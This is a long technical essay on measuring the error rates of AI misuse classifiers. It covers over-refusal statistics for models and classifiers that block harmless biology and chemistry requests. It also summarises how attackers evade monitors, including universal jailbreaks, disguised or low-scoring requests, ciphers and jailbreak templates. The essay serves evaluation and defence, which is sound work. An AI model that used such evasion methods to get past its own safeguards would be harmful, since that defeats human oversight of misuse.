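|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis only | 430 | 1% | 49% |
| Analysis, and proofs of concept scored 1 or 2 | 587 | 28% | 62% |
| Analysis, and all proofs of concept | 860 | 51% | 74% |

GPT-6 Astra's error rate rises from 1% to 51% with no change in its behavior, so almost all of the higher figure comes from how a false positive is defined. Opus 5.5 looks imprecise under either definition. Real users send a different mix of requests, so neither column predicts how often they will be wrongly blocked.

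### Requests, sessions and users

The false positive rate depends on whether blocks are counted per request or per session, as well as on the definition of a false positive. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, and its errors are independent, a session of 100 harmless requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one block. A company could truthfully report either figure, and most readers would find the first much more reassuring.

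Converting a per-session block rate to a per-request rate is harder than the reverse, because blocks cluster. If 5% of sessions contain a block and every session has 100 requests, the share of requests blocked could be as low as 0.05%, if each affected session had one block. It could be as high as 5% if the classifier blocked every request in those sessions, as it might for a virologist.

Two of Anthropic's figures may be closer than they look, because one counts queries and the other counts sessions. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tried on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 0.05% of queries, while Fable 5's triggered in under 5% of sessions. If each session had 100 queries and the blocks were scattered across sessions, blocking 0.05% of queries would affect about 5% of sessions. The two systems cover different subjects, though, and both figures include correct blocks. Readers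 also mix up the units. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the safeguards fire about 5% of the time on a user's natural set of queries, which would be a far higher rate than 5% of sessions if most sessions contain many queries.

When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, the conversation falls back from Fable to Opus, a weaker model, and stays there until the user switches back. A single block on the tenth of 100 requests can therefore lead to 91 answers from Opus. If the user returns to Fable, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again, so one mistake can produce several blocks.

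### Reading the under-5% figure

In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests but trigger, on average, "in less than 5% of sessions". That figure counts correct and mistaken blocks together, so it is not a false positive rate. It is also an average over all users, including the many who never mention biology or security. A microbiologist could meet a fallback in almost every session without noticeably changing the average.

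To get from there to a false positive rate per request, a reader would need the block rate, the precision of those blocks, and the prevalence of harmful requests:

false positive rate = block rate × (1 − precision) ÷ (1 − prevalence)

The under-5% figure gives none of the three, and precision and prevalence both depend on whether the yardstick is policy or harm. Suppose the classifiers block 0.2% of requests, and the policy covers 90% of the blocked requests, but only 10% could have helped someone do harm. When few requests overall are prohibited or harmful, dividing by only the acceptable requests gives nearly the same result as dividing by all requests, so the false positive rate is about 0.02% on the policy yardstick and 0.18% on the harm yardstick. At Fable 5's launch the gap was probably wide, since the policy covered most biology and very few people who ask about biology are planning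 a weapon.

How a provider defines a false positive can affect a customer's bill. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-development classifiers stop before the model has produced any output. It says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards and that these categories have the lowest false positive rates, but it doesn't give the rates. On the same help page, it warns that a large fraction of dual-use biology requests, including drug design, still fall back to Opus. A low false positive rate in biology is easiest to explain if Anthropic counts those blocks as correct. In that case, a chemist designing a drug may pay for a block that Anthropic doesn't consider a mistake.

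### When experts disagree

Experts can disagree about a request even when they apply the same standard. The three experts who scored the proofs of concept for Saebo and colleagues had more than five years of experience on average, worked from detailed guidelines, and could follow links to public information about each flaw. Pairs of experts gave the same score 52.5% of the time and agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe (1 or 2) or risky (3 or 4) 82.4% of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.615.

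About 18% of the pairs of expert verdicts disagreed on whether a request was safe. When one of three experts dissents, two of the three pairs disagree, which implies that roughly a quarter of the proofs of concept had a dissenter. A classifier that copied one expert perfectly would still look wrong to another on about 18% of the proofs of concept. If an auditor reports a 5% error rate on dual-use requests, that rate is smaller than the rate at which the experts who could check it disagree with each other.

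These experts judged only what the finished work would let someone do. Labellers of real traffic may also have to guess who is asking and why, so they will probably agree less often.

The expert scores do reflect real differences in risk, even though individual experts often disagree. Saebo and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, try to build exploits with and without working proofs of concept. For proofs scored 4, the model succeeded on 15 of 27 tasks without the proof and 26 with it. For proofs scored 3, its successes rose only from 14 of 24 to 17.

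Clear cases cause much less disagreement. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), annotators agreed perfectly on which responses were false refusals of benign prompts. Their task was easier because the prompts were already classed as benign, so they mainly had to recognise a refusal.

Language models can also label requests, and they tend to be consistent. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) reports that five models sorted 3,133 prompts into requests for runnable malicious software and requests for knowledge. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.876 out of 1 on the final set of prompts and 0.775 on a collection with more ambiguous wording. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right. This matters for Anthropic's figures, because the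 company used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions it used to compare Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.

### A published rule and separate counts

Most of the dispute over what to count would end if developers published the rule they use to label blocks as right or wrong. They would have to state the standard they apply, the version of the policy in force, whether the labeller judges the message alone or everything the model read, what the labeller knows about the user, and what happens when labellers disagree.

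*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) offers a partial precedent. Its appendix prints a list of harmless topics that Anthropic researchers wrote and used to generate training examples. Including those examples made the classifiers over 40% more robust to attack. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced false positives by adding topics to the list that a previous version had blocked too often. A written list of what a classifier should allow can improve the classifier and give outsiders something to check it against.

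Developers should also count benign and dual-use blocks separately. A classifier might block 1,000 cybersecurity requests, of which 300 are benign, 500 are low-risk dual use and 200 belong to the two categories that the policy means to block. A reader who thinks the margin is legitimate can count only the benign blocks as mistakes, which gives 30%, while one who thinks it isn't can add the dual-use blocks, which gives 80%. Both can work from the same published counts. With a single total, readers couldn't separate the two kinds of block or tell whether the company had improved its classifier or merely narrowed its margin.

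Anthropic has partly disclosed how it labels cybersecurity requests. The Fable 5.1 system card reports separately on harmful requests, searches for vulnerabilities and defensive coding, and the four categories show roughly how the company would label each one. In biology, the two standards differ more and outsiders have less information, because Anthropic's announcement of the rules it rewrote in August gives only examples of what they allow and block.

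## How error rates are measured on test sets and real traffic

An auditor can measure a classifier's errors on a test set, which is a collection of prompts already labeled with how the classifier should treat them. An auditor can also sample requests from real users and have people judge whether the classifier treated each one correctly. Test sets take little effort to run and can be reused, but people chose the prompts, so the mix may differ from what users send. A sample of real traffic has the right mix, but harmful requests are so rare that an auditor can read thousands of requests without finding any.

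### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest in 2023 to measure how often models refuse safe requests because of alarming words. They wrote 250 safe prompts of ten types. One type uses words with double meanings, as in asking how to kill a Python process (a running program). They added 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording, so that a model couldn't do well by answering everything. People marked each response as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Meta's Llama 2, run with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts.

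OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues released in 2024, automated most of this work. A language model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote them as harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, and other models filtered out any that remained harmful. This produced about 80,000 prompts, too many to mark by hand, so the researchers scored the full set by searching responses for phrases typical of refusals. They also picked out about 1,000 harder prompts that several leading models had refused.

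Newer tests cover narrower subjects and can include the classifiers as well as the model. BioTIER, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, contains benign, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, tested with its safeguards on, allowed 95.3% of benign requests and refused 82.9% of those it should have refused. Astra missed about half as many high-risk requests as its predecessor, Sol, but wrongly blocked nearly five times as many benign ones (4.7% against 1%).

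BioTIER also counts "soft" refusals, which are responses that a jury of models classifies as not really answering the question. A search for stock refusal phrases would miss many of these.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports error rates for two open-weight input classifiers tested on their own. Their developer, Astroware AI, ran them on seven public sets of prompts. On average, the smaller classifier flagged 4.3% of the safe prompts and missed 9.5% of the harmful ones, while the larger flagged 3.5% of the safe ones. The developers then reviewed the remaining failures and concluded that most of the apparent misses were prompts the test sets had mislabelled as harmful. They may well be right, but a review of failures alone can only improve a score, because it leaves out the prompts where the classifier agreed with a wrong label.

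### Why these rates don't carry over to traffic

A 4.3% rate of wrongful blocks on a test set is no reason to expect 43,000 wrongful blocks per million requests in production, because most real requests look nothing like the test prompts. People ask for recipes, emails and spreadsheet formulas, which a weapons classifier will almost never block.

The rate on traffic is an average over the different kinds of request, weighted by how common each kind is:

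false positive rate on traffic = sum of (share of harmless requests of each kind × false positive rate for that kind)

Suppose 1% of harmless requests resemble the test prompts, and the classifier blocks 5% of those and 0.01% of the rest. It then blocks about 0.06% of harmless requests overall. The developer can measure the 5% on the test set but needs real traffic to measure the other numbers.

Some test sets are designed to produce higher error rates than real traffic would. OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. OR-Bench's hard subset also inflates error rates, since its prompts were selected because models refused them.

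A test can also make a classifier look better than it is. *HaloGuard 1.0* points out that prompts written by language models tend to be clean and uniform in style, which inflates measured accuracy. Real users paste in error logs and leave sentences unfinished, and their conversations can run for hours.

Developers sometimes tune a classifier on the same test that others use to judge it. *Constitutional Classifiers* explains that Anthropic tried many combinations of thresholds for its first constitutional classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. One limit allowed false positives on OR-Bench to increase by at most five percentage points. An increase below five points on OR-Bench therefore shows that the tuning worked, but little else.

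Test sets are still the best way to compare two versions of a classifier, because both run on the same prompts, so a change in traffic can't explain a difference in their error rates.

### Training from written rules, and a test on real conversations

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), Anthropic measured the same classifiers on both random traffic and specialist questions. Training starts from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the classifier should allow and block. The version for chemical weapons lists explaining high-school chemistry as harmless and purifying restricted chemicals as harmful.

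For each item on its list, Anthropic has a language model without refusal training write requests and answers, so every example comes with a label. Anthropic translates and paraphrases the examples, wraps some in known jailbreaks, and adds ordinary harmless text. It then trains smaller language models on the result. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the list and generate new examples.

An early prototype, which covered biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic had built it to resist attack and accepted the high refusal rate. Improved training lowered the rate to about 1.74% under the same rules. The best-known figure, 0.38 percentage points, comes from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons.

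To get that figure, the researchers drew 5,000 conversations at random from free and paying users and compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate with and without the classifiers. The classifiers raised it by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The count includes any justified blocks, but requests for help with chemical weapons are so rare that nearly all 19 were probably mistakes.

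With the classifiers, the model refused over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Results for chemistry were much worse than the average:

| What the classifiers read | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more refusals |
| Chemistry questions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations | 3.4 points more refusals |
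| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26.05% |

The same classifiers wrongly blocked about one in four graduate chemistry questions, 17 times the rate on the easier exam. The paper attributes the gap to the classifiers' limited understanding of difficult material. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which supports that explanation. Graduate chemistry probably also includes more questions about making and purifying compounds, which is close to what the classifiers are meant to detect.

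The bottom row is more relevant than the top one to anyone planning to use such a model in a chemistry department. It is still a test result, though, and working chemists mostly don't ask exam questions. The WildChat row is closer to what the public asks, and even there the classifiers added about nine times as many refusals as on random traffic.

### The 2026 version and its 0.05%

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues described a system that needs much less compute. A probe screens exchanges and passes some of them to a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score is a weighted average, with 55% from the probe and 45% from the second classifier.

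The system's flag rate of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment throughout December 2025, in which it scored real requests but its verdicts didn't affect users. It added about a fortieth as much computation as having one classifier read every exchange in full, and 3.5% as much as the previous generation of classifiers.

The paper compares this 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the nearly eightfold drop overstates the improvement because the earlier study sampled conversations and the new one counted queries. If conversations averaged seven or eight queries and none had more than one blocked query, both figures would describe the same rate. The subject matter also changed, from chemical weapons alone to a wider set of weapons.

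A table in the same paper offers a fairer comparison, because it counts queries throughout:

| System | Production queries refused | Computing cost, with the previous generation as 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading request and answer | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5 |

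On these numbers, the final system refuses about a third fewer queries than its predecessor but more than either intermediate design. Its main improvement is lower cost.

Classifiers with the same overall refusal rate can also differ in whom they block. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe still flagged benign scientific requests more often than the classifiers that read text did.

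### Recall without precision

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (July 2026) reports the combined recall of the two stages of its monitor, a topical classifier and a safety reasoner.

| Subject | Recall on prompts | Recall on answers | Recall overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The test examples are deliberately hard. OpenAI took borderline and plausibly high-risk cases from production traffic, added conversations that its investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and filled the gaps with synthetic examples. Subject experts and OpenAI employees checked the examples. The card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test set built in the same way. A recall of 80.6% on such a set isn't an estimate of the share of harmful cyber requests caught in practice, because blatant requests are probably easier to catch and skilled attackers may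 evade the monitor more often than the test examples do.

The overall figures are higher than those in either column to their left, so they presumably count a case as caught if the monitor flags the prompt or the answer. If so, the two checks tend to miss the same cases. Both checks missed 19.4% of the cyber examples, compared with the roughly 5% expected if their misses were independent. When the monitor missed a cyber prompt, it also missed the answer about 77% of the time. In biology the figure is about 42%, so checking the answer catches a larger share of the cases missed at the prompt.

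OpenAI gives no precision or false positive rate alongside these recalls, so a reader can't tell how many harmless users the monitor stops. The card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol over-refused about 1% of benign biology prompts, but that test covers only the model's own refusals. Astra's 4.7% on BioTIER is more informative because it includes the safeguards, although it too comes from chosen prompts.

### A worked audit

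A developer can use its own traffic to estimate how many real requests its classifiers wrongly block, which it can't do from a test set. In a hypothetical case, a model receives 10 million requests in a month and its classifiers block 20,000 of them. The auditor draws 1,000 of the blocked requests at random, and reviewers judge 700 of them harmless. The estimate is therefore about 14,000 wrongly blocked requests, or 0.14% of the month's traffic.

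The share of mistaken blocks is therefore about 70%. The margin of error for a proportion p in a random sample of n is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

which comes to just under 3 percentage points here. Scaled up, about 14,000 of the 20,000 blocks were mistakes, give or take 600, and about 6,000 were correct. Precision is 30% and the false positive rate is about 0.14%. A thousand labels have settled one side of the audit fairly well.

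The margin of error accounts only for chance in which requests were sampled, not for reviewers misjudging them. In *CyberDualEval*, experts disagreed with each other on about 18% of their verdicts on whether a proof of concept was safe.

Misses are far harder to estimate. The auditor samples 3,000 of the 9.98 million unblocked requests and finds nothing harmful, but this sample is too small to show that the classifier misses almost nothing. If a share r of the unblocked requests were harmful, the chance of drawing 3,000 with none harmful would be (1 − r) to the power 3,000, which is still 5% when r is 0.1%. Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the harmful share could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n after n draws with none harmful.

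A miss rate of 0.1% in 9.98 million requests is about 10,000 misses. With 6,000 correct blocks, recall would be 6,000 ÷ 16,000, or 38%. The same clean sample is also consistent with 100% recall.

To show that recall is at least 90%, the auditor would have to rule out more than about 670 misses, which takes around 45,000 labelled requests, none of them harmful. Showing 99% recall takes nearly half a million such requests. The estimate is also sensitive to labelling errors. If a reviewer wrongly marks one of the 3,000 requests as harmful, the estimate rises by more than 3,300 misses.

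These calculations assume independent draws, and their results can depend heavily on that assumption. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) tested a system that screens plans for editing genomes. It refused none of 288 legitimate plans, so the upper limit on its rate of wrongful refusal was 1.03%. But they had generated all 288 plans from three templates, and 280 of the plans differed only in the name of one gene. Counting the three templates as the independent cases raises the limit to 63.2%. They report both numbers. An auditor faces the same problem when a sample contains hundreds of requests from a few heavy users.

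### Sampling near the threshold

A classifier scores every request, so the auditor can sample most heavily where misses are most likely. Suppose 100,000 of the unblocked requests scored just below the threshold. The auditor uses 2,000 of the 3,000 labels on this band and finds 40 harmful requests, or 2%. That implies about 2,000 misses in the band, with a likely range of 1,400 to 2,600.

More than half the time, a sample spread evenly over all unblocked traffic would have contained none of the 2,000 harmful requests in the band. By concentrating the sample on the band, the auditor learns that recall is probably no higher than about 75%. The developer also learns that lowering the threshold to block the whole band would stop 2,000 more harmful requests and 98,000 more harmless ones.

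The auditor has to weight the results by the size of each band:

estimated misses = sum of (requests in each band × harmful share of that band's sample)

Without the weights, 40 harmful requests in 3,000 labels would look like 133,000 misses in the whole traffic.

This method leaves only 1,000 labels for the other 9.88 million requests. Even if all 1,000 labeled requests are clean, there could still be about 30,000 misses among the 9.88 million. The lowest recall consistent with the evidence falls from 38% to about 16%, even though the auditor now has a much better idea of where the classifier fails.

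The auditor could use a slower and more capable model to look for harmful requests that the classifier missed. This second model would read a million of the low-scoring requests, chosen at random, and people would check only the ones it flags. If none of those is harmful, the second model would probably detect no more than about 30 misses among all the low-scoring requests. This method doesn't count harmful requests that both models miss.

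### Why audits also need attackers

People who want to get past a classifier try to write requests that score low, so their successes end up in low-scoring traffic, where random samples are least informative. Skilled attackers may also have been absent during the month the auditor examined. Developers therefore red-team the classifiers, paying people and running automated systems to attack them.

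OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours searching for jailbreaks that would work across many requests to GPT-5.6. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made changes.

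That zero applies to one attack. The UK AI Security Institute found new universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and expected further work to turn up more. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, which an ordinary attacker can't. Even so, sampling everyday traffic would not have revealed these weaknesses before someone exploited them.

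Red-team results also have sampling error. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation. If the new system were no better than the old one, attackers would have found about four on average, and one or none roughly 12% of the time. The improvement is therefore likely, but the counts alone don't prove it. Such counts also can't be converted into recall on real traffic, because they depend on how hard the attackers tried.

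### Unequal error rates

The 0.14% in the worked audit is an average over all requests. Suppose 2% of the requests are in one language, and the classifier wrongly blocks 1.6% of those and 0.11% of the rest. The average is still 0.14%, but requests in that language are wrongly blocked about 15 times as often as the others and account for nearly a quarter of the mistaken blocks.

David Hartmann and colleagues found this sort of imbalance in commercial moderation services, which websites use to screen posts for hate speech. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), they sent about five million queries to five services, including OpenAI's and Amazon's. The services often treated words that name a group, such as "black", as signs of hate. They wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that argued against hate speech, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hateful messages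 written in coded language, so the same people could lose harmless posts and still see abuse aimed at them.

Classifiers for weapons or hacking detect different content, so they may not show those particular disparities. They could still develop others in the same way, because a classifier learns any cue that accompanies harm in its training examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* identifies language as one such cue. Attackers translate requests to disguise them, and if a developer's training examples in other languages are mainly attacks, the classifier can learn to treat the language itself as suspicious. Astroware tried to prevent this by including both harmful and harmless examples in each of 46 languages.

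Anthropic's 2025 input classifier had a rule that could cause similar trouble. The classifier was told to flag any conversation in which a user tries to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content, and any text too garbled to understand. *Constitutional Classifiers* prints the rule in full. It makes sense against attackers who invent codes, but it would also flag a linguist describing an undocumented language or a teenager describing an invented one.

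An auditor can measure disparities between languages or dialects by putting the same harmless questions to the classifier in each and comparing the false positive rates. Native speakers should write the questions, since a translation from standard English loses the spelling and idiom that might trigger a block. The questions should also be fairly close to the classifier's subject, because everyday questions may produce too few blocks to compare. If the true rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, a thousand everyday questions in each language will produce only about one block and two blocks.

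Comparing precision between groups would be misleading, because precision also depends on how many harmful requests each group sends. Dialect is harder to study than language because usage logs rarely record it, so the auditor would have to guess it from the text.

### Requests that drop out before scoring

Many audits use a language model to label requests, and the model may refuse to label the most dangerous ones. How the auditor handles those refusals can greatly change the result. Ali and colleagues showed this when they asked Claude models to judge whether protein sequences were hazardous, using 482 safe stand-ins for toxins and 362 benign sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to judge 368 of the stand-ins (76%) but only 24 of the benign sequences (7%).

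Opus judged 114 of the 482 stand-ins and refused to judge the rest. It recognised 32 of the 114, a recall of 28% if refusals are left out. Counting each refusal as a warning of hazard raises recall to 83% (400 of 482), but also raises the false positive rate from 1.5% to 8%. For a system that lets a sequence through whenever the judge gives no verdict, refusals should count as misses, which puts recall under 7%.

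The way refusals are counted can make results very misleading. With its refusals left out, Claude Sonnet 5 had a recall of 2% and no false positives. Counting refusals as warnings raised its recall to 83%, close to that of Opus, but it then also stopped 38% of the benign sequences.

A refusal has the same effect on the user as a block, so any count of what users experience should include refusals. But refusals are poor evidence that the model understood the sequence. Ali and colleagues make the same distinction, and note that a refusal is correlated with hazard but is not a judgement about it.

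Dropped items would also distort the example audit. Of the 1,000 sampled blocks, 300 were harmful requests and 700 were harmless. Suppose a labelling model returns a refusal instead of a label for 60% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. If the auditor discards those requests, 120 harmful and 630 harmless ones remain, and the share of mistaken blocks appears to be 84% instead of 70%. Discarding refused items from the sample of unblocked requests would hide misses and inflate recall.

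Fixing this takes little work. Ali and colleagues record refusals, missing calls, technical failures and scored answers separately, and publish the counts for hazardous and benign items. Readers can then recalculate the rates using whichever convention fits their purpose. In an audit of blocked requests, people with the right expertise should also label the items the model refused, since those are the most likely to be harmful.

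## Which layer made the mistake

A developer that learns its product stops 2% of harmless requests can't fix the problem until it knows which layer stopped them. If the model refused, the developer has to change the model's training. If a classifier stopped them, the developer needs to adjust that classifier, and changing the input classifier may not fix the output classifier's mistakes. Some blocks come from another company's filters. Microsoft runs its own filters over nearly all the models it sells through its Azure cloud, so a customer who complains to the model's developer about one of those blocks is complaining to the wrong company.

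A total refusal rate can hide which layer blocked the requests. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard. When the agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 44% of the routine tasks were refused. The provider's filters blocked 40% and the model itself refused 4%, so retraining the model to be less cautious could have recovered at most one in eleven of the lost tasks.

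Even with the filters switched off, the model might have refused some of the blocked tasks. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it, the filters again blocked 40% of the tasks and the model rejected another 20%, a third of those that reached it. However, the question itself probably made the model more likely to reject tasks.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tried to infer the layer responsible from the refusals themselves. They gave 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models and found that Anthropic's refused far more often than the others. They attribute this to the route a request takes to the model rather than to the model's weights, partly because 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals received the same reason code. That is weak evidence, since a refusal by the model itself on safety grounds would presumably get the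 same code. They have better evidence from varying the system prompt for five models, which moved refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. A model's own refusals would probably shift with its instructions more than a classifier's blocks would.

### Counting blocks and refusals separately

Anyone who runs the classifier can separate its blocks from the model's own refusals exactly. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a classifier screened prompts before they reached a model. When it blocked a prompt, the system returned a fixed message and never called the model, so no prompt could count as both a block and a refusal. The researchers searched the stored responses for that exact message, then had a language model pick out the refusals among the rest. A looser search would have counted some of the model's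 refusals as blocks. The method needs no new responses, so it also works on old experiments.

The experiment used 100 harmful prompts in each condition. It kept the classifier (WildGuard, an open-weight model that reads text) and the two target models the same, and varied what the classifier received.

| What the classifier could read | Classifier blocks per 100 prompts | Model refusals per 100 prompts | Classifier's share of refusals |
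|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful content | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Only the first two conditions can occur in a live system, because a deployed classifier never gets the undisguised version. The third can occur in a test if the evaluator's software passes the classifier the wrong field.

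The total number of refusals doesn't show which layer produced them. In one comparison, a system whose classifier could read the whole input refused all 100 prompts, and the classifier produced 99 of those refusals. Another system, whose classifier couldn't read the harmful part, refused 91, and none of those refusals came from the classifier.

The classifier's share of refusals is also a poor measure of how much harm it prevents. It blocked 28 of the disguised requests to one model, but harmful answers fell only from 57 without the classifier to 48 with it, a difference small enough to be chance. Many of the blocked requests would not have produced a harmful answer anyway. When the requests were undisguised, WildGuard blocked all 100 for both models, preventing 5 harmful answers from one and 45 from the other.

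Zhang and colleagues also ran the classifiers on harmless prompts, 100 of each kind:

| Classifier | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous | Ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 10 | 1 |

WildGuard looks like the better classifier on harmful prompts alone, but it also blocks 13 times as many ordinary harmless prompts. That ratio is very uncertain because each cell has only 100 prompts.

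When the researchers put the same prompts in a form that neither classifier could read, each classifier blocked 0 of 300, harmful or harmless. A false positive rate of zero can therefore mean that the classifier could not read the prompts, so an auditor should report it only alongside the recall from the same set-up.

### Classifiers tested on their own

LatchBio, a biology software company whose staff helped to write *BioSecBench-Refusal*, couldn't tell which of a provider's safeguards had blocked a request, because customers see the same refusal whichever one it was. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes a follow-up that tested six open-source input classifiers without a language model. The company took 33 of the harmful tasks and 40 of the legitimate ones, pasted the attached data into the prompt, ran each task three times and used the majority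 verdict.

Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the harmful tasks but also blocked 55% of the legitimate ones. Two others did worse than chance. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 24% of the harmful tasks and blocked 28% of the legitimate ones, while Nvidia's Nemotron caught 9% and blocked 12%.

Mistral's Shieldstral gives each request a score and lets the user choose the threshold. It gave the harmful tasks an average score of 0.005 and the legitimate ones 0.072, which is the reverse of the correct order. Changing the threshold can't fix that ranking, but a developer who looked only at the number of wrongly blocked users might spend weeks adjusting it.

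The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes. Five of the six blocked a gene drive against malaria, a toolkit for engineering *Salmonella* and a study of how a meningitis virus binds, and four blocked an Ebola diagnostic test. Requiring two of these classifiers to agree before blocking would still have blocked all four.

The categories the classifiers gave were also unreliable. Llama Guard 4 applied its indiscriminate weapons category 34 times to legitimate research and 3 times to harmful tasks. It mostly caught the harmful tasks under a category for abusing code tools, apparently because they contained scripts or sequence files. A correct verdict therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier recognised the hazard.

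These tasks were very hard because the hazard often lay in a data file that takes analysis to interpret, and a classifier that reads the prompt once can't run that analysis. The results are good evidence that open classifiers react to the names of diseases, but we can't infer much from them about the classifiers that Anthropic or OpenAI run.

The BELLS comparisons, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA and its collaborators, cover a wider range of harms. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared specialised classifiers with general language models that they simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. A specialised product called LLM Guard caught about 80% of jailbreaks but only 0.2% of plainly worded harmful requests. (The paper's summary table appears to have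 the headings for these two rates swapped; its results by category support this reading.)

LLM Guard also had a false positive rate of 0%, but that figure covers only plainly worded harmless prompts. According to the accompanying post, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, most specialised systems flagged anything written in a familiar jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

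*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the successor to the 2025 test, measures that error. It tested 33 systems with separate sets of requests, answers and jailbreaks, and counted a harmless request in a jailbreak template as harmless. Lakera Guard wrongly flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests in jailbreak templates, compared with 10.1% of plain harmless prompts in the 2025 test. On ordinary requests and answers, the best specialised classifiers had caught up with general models, which revises the main finding of the 2025 test.

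| Test | Classifier | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatchBio, biology tasks | Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| LatchBio, biology tasks | Nemotron | 9% | 12% |
| BELLS 2025, plain requests | GPT-4 | 87% | 1.5% |
| BELLS 2025, plain requests | Lakera Guard | 67% | 10.1% |
| BELLS-O, requests | Qwen3Guard | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| BELLS-O, requests | Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 1.7% |
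| BELLS-O, answers | Qwen3Guard | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| BELLS-O, answers | Ministral 3B | 96.1% | 6.9% |
| BELLS-O, jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| BELLS-O, jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% |

Ministral 3B wrongly flagged answers about four times as often as requests, so a developer who tested it only as an input classifier would underestimate how often it wrongly flags outputs. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless requests in *BELLS-O*, yet a version of it blocked 14 of 40 legitimate biology tasks in LatchBio's test. Waibl and colleagues deliberately left borderline content out of *BELLS-O*, and such content is common in legitimate pathogen research.

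A classifier's results don't reliably predict what the model behind it will refuse, even when the same model does both jobs. Mariaccia and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses contradicted its own classifications on about 30% of prompts, usually because it answered a prompt it had classified as harmful. Mistral Large's responses contradicted its classifications on over 50%.

### What the interface reveals

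Customers can't run these tests on a provider's private classifiers, but they can read the signals that come back with each response.

| Service | Sign of a classifier block | Does it show whether the request or the answer caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Stop reason "refusal", with a category that may be null | Indirectly, from how much the model had written |
| OpenAI API | Error code cyber_policy, or a different model named in the response | No |
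| Gemini API | HTTP 400 error with a reason code | Only for some codes |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | A block reason for the prompt, or a finish reason for the answer | Yes |
| Azure | Separate filter results for prompt and answer | Yes |

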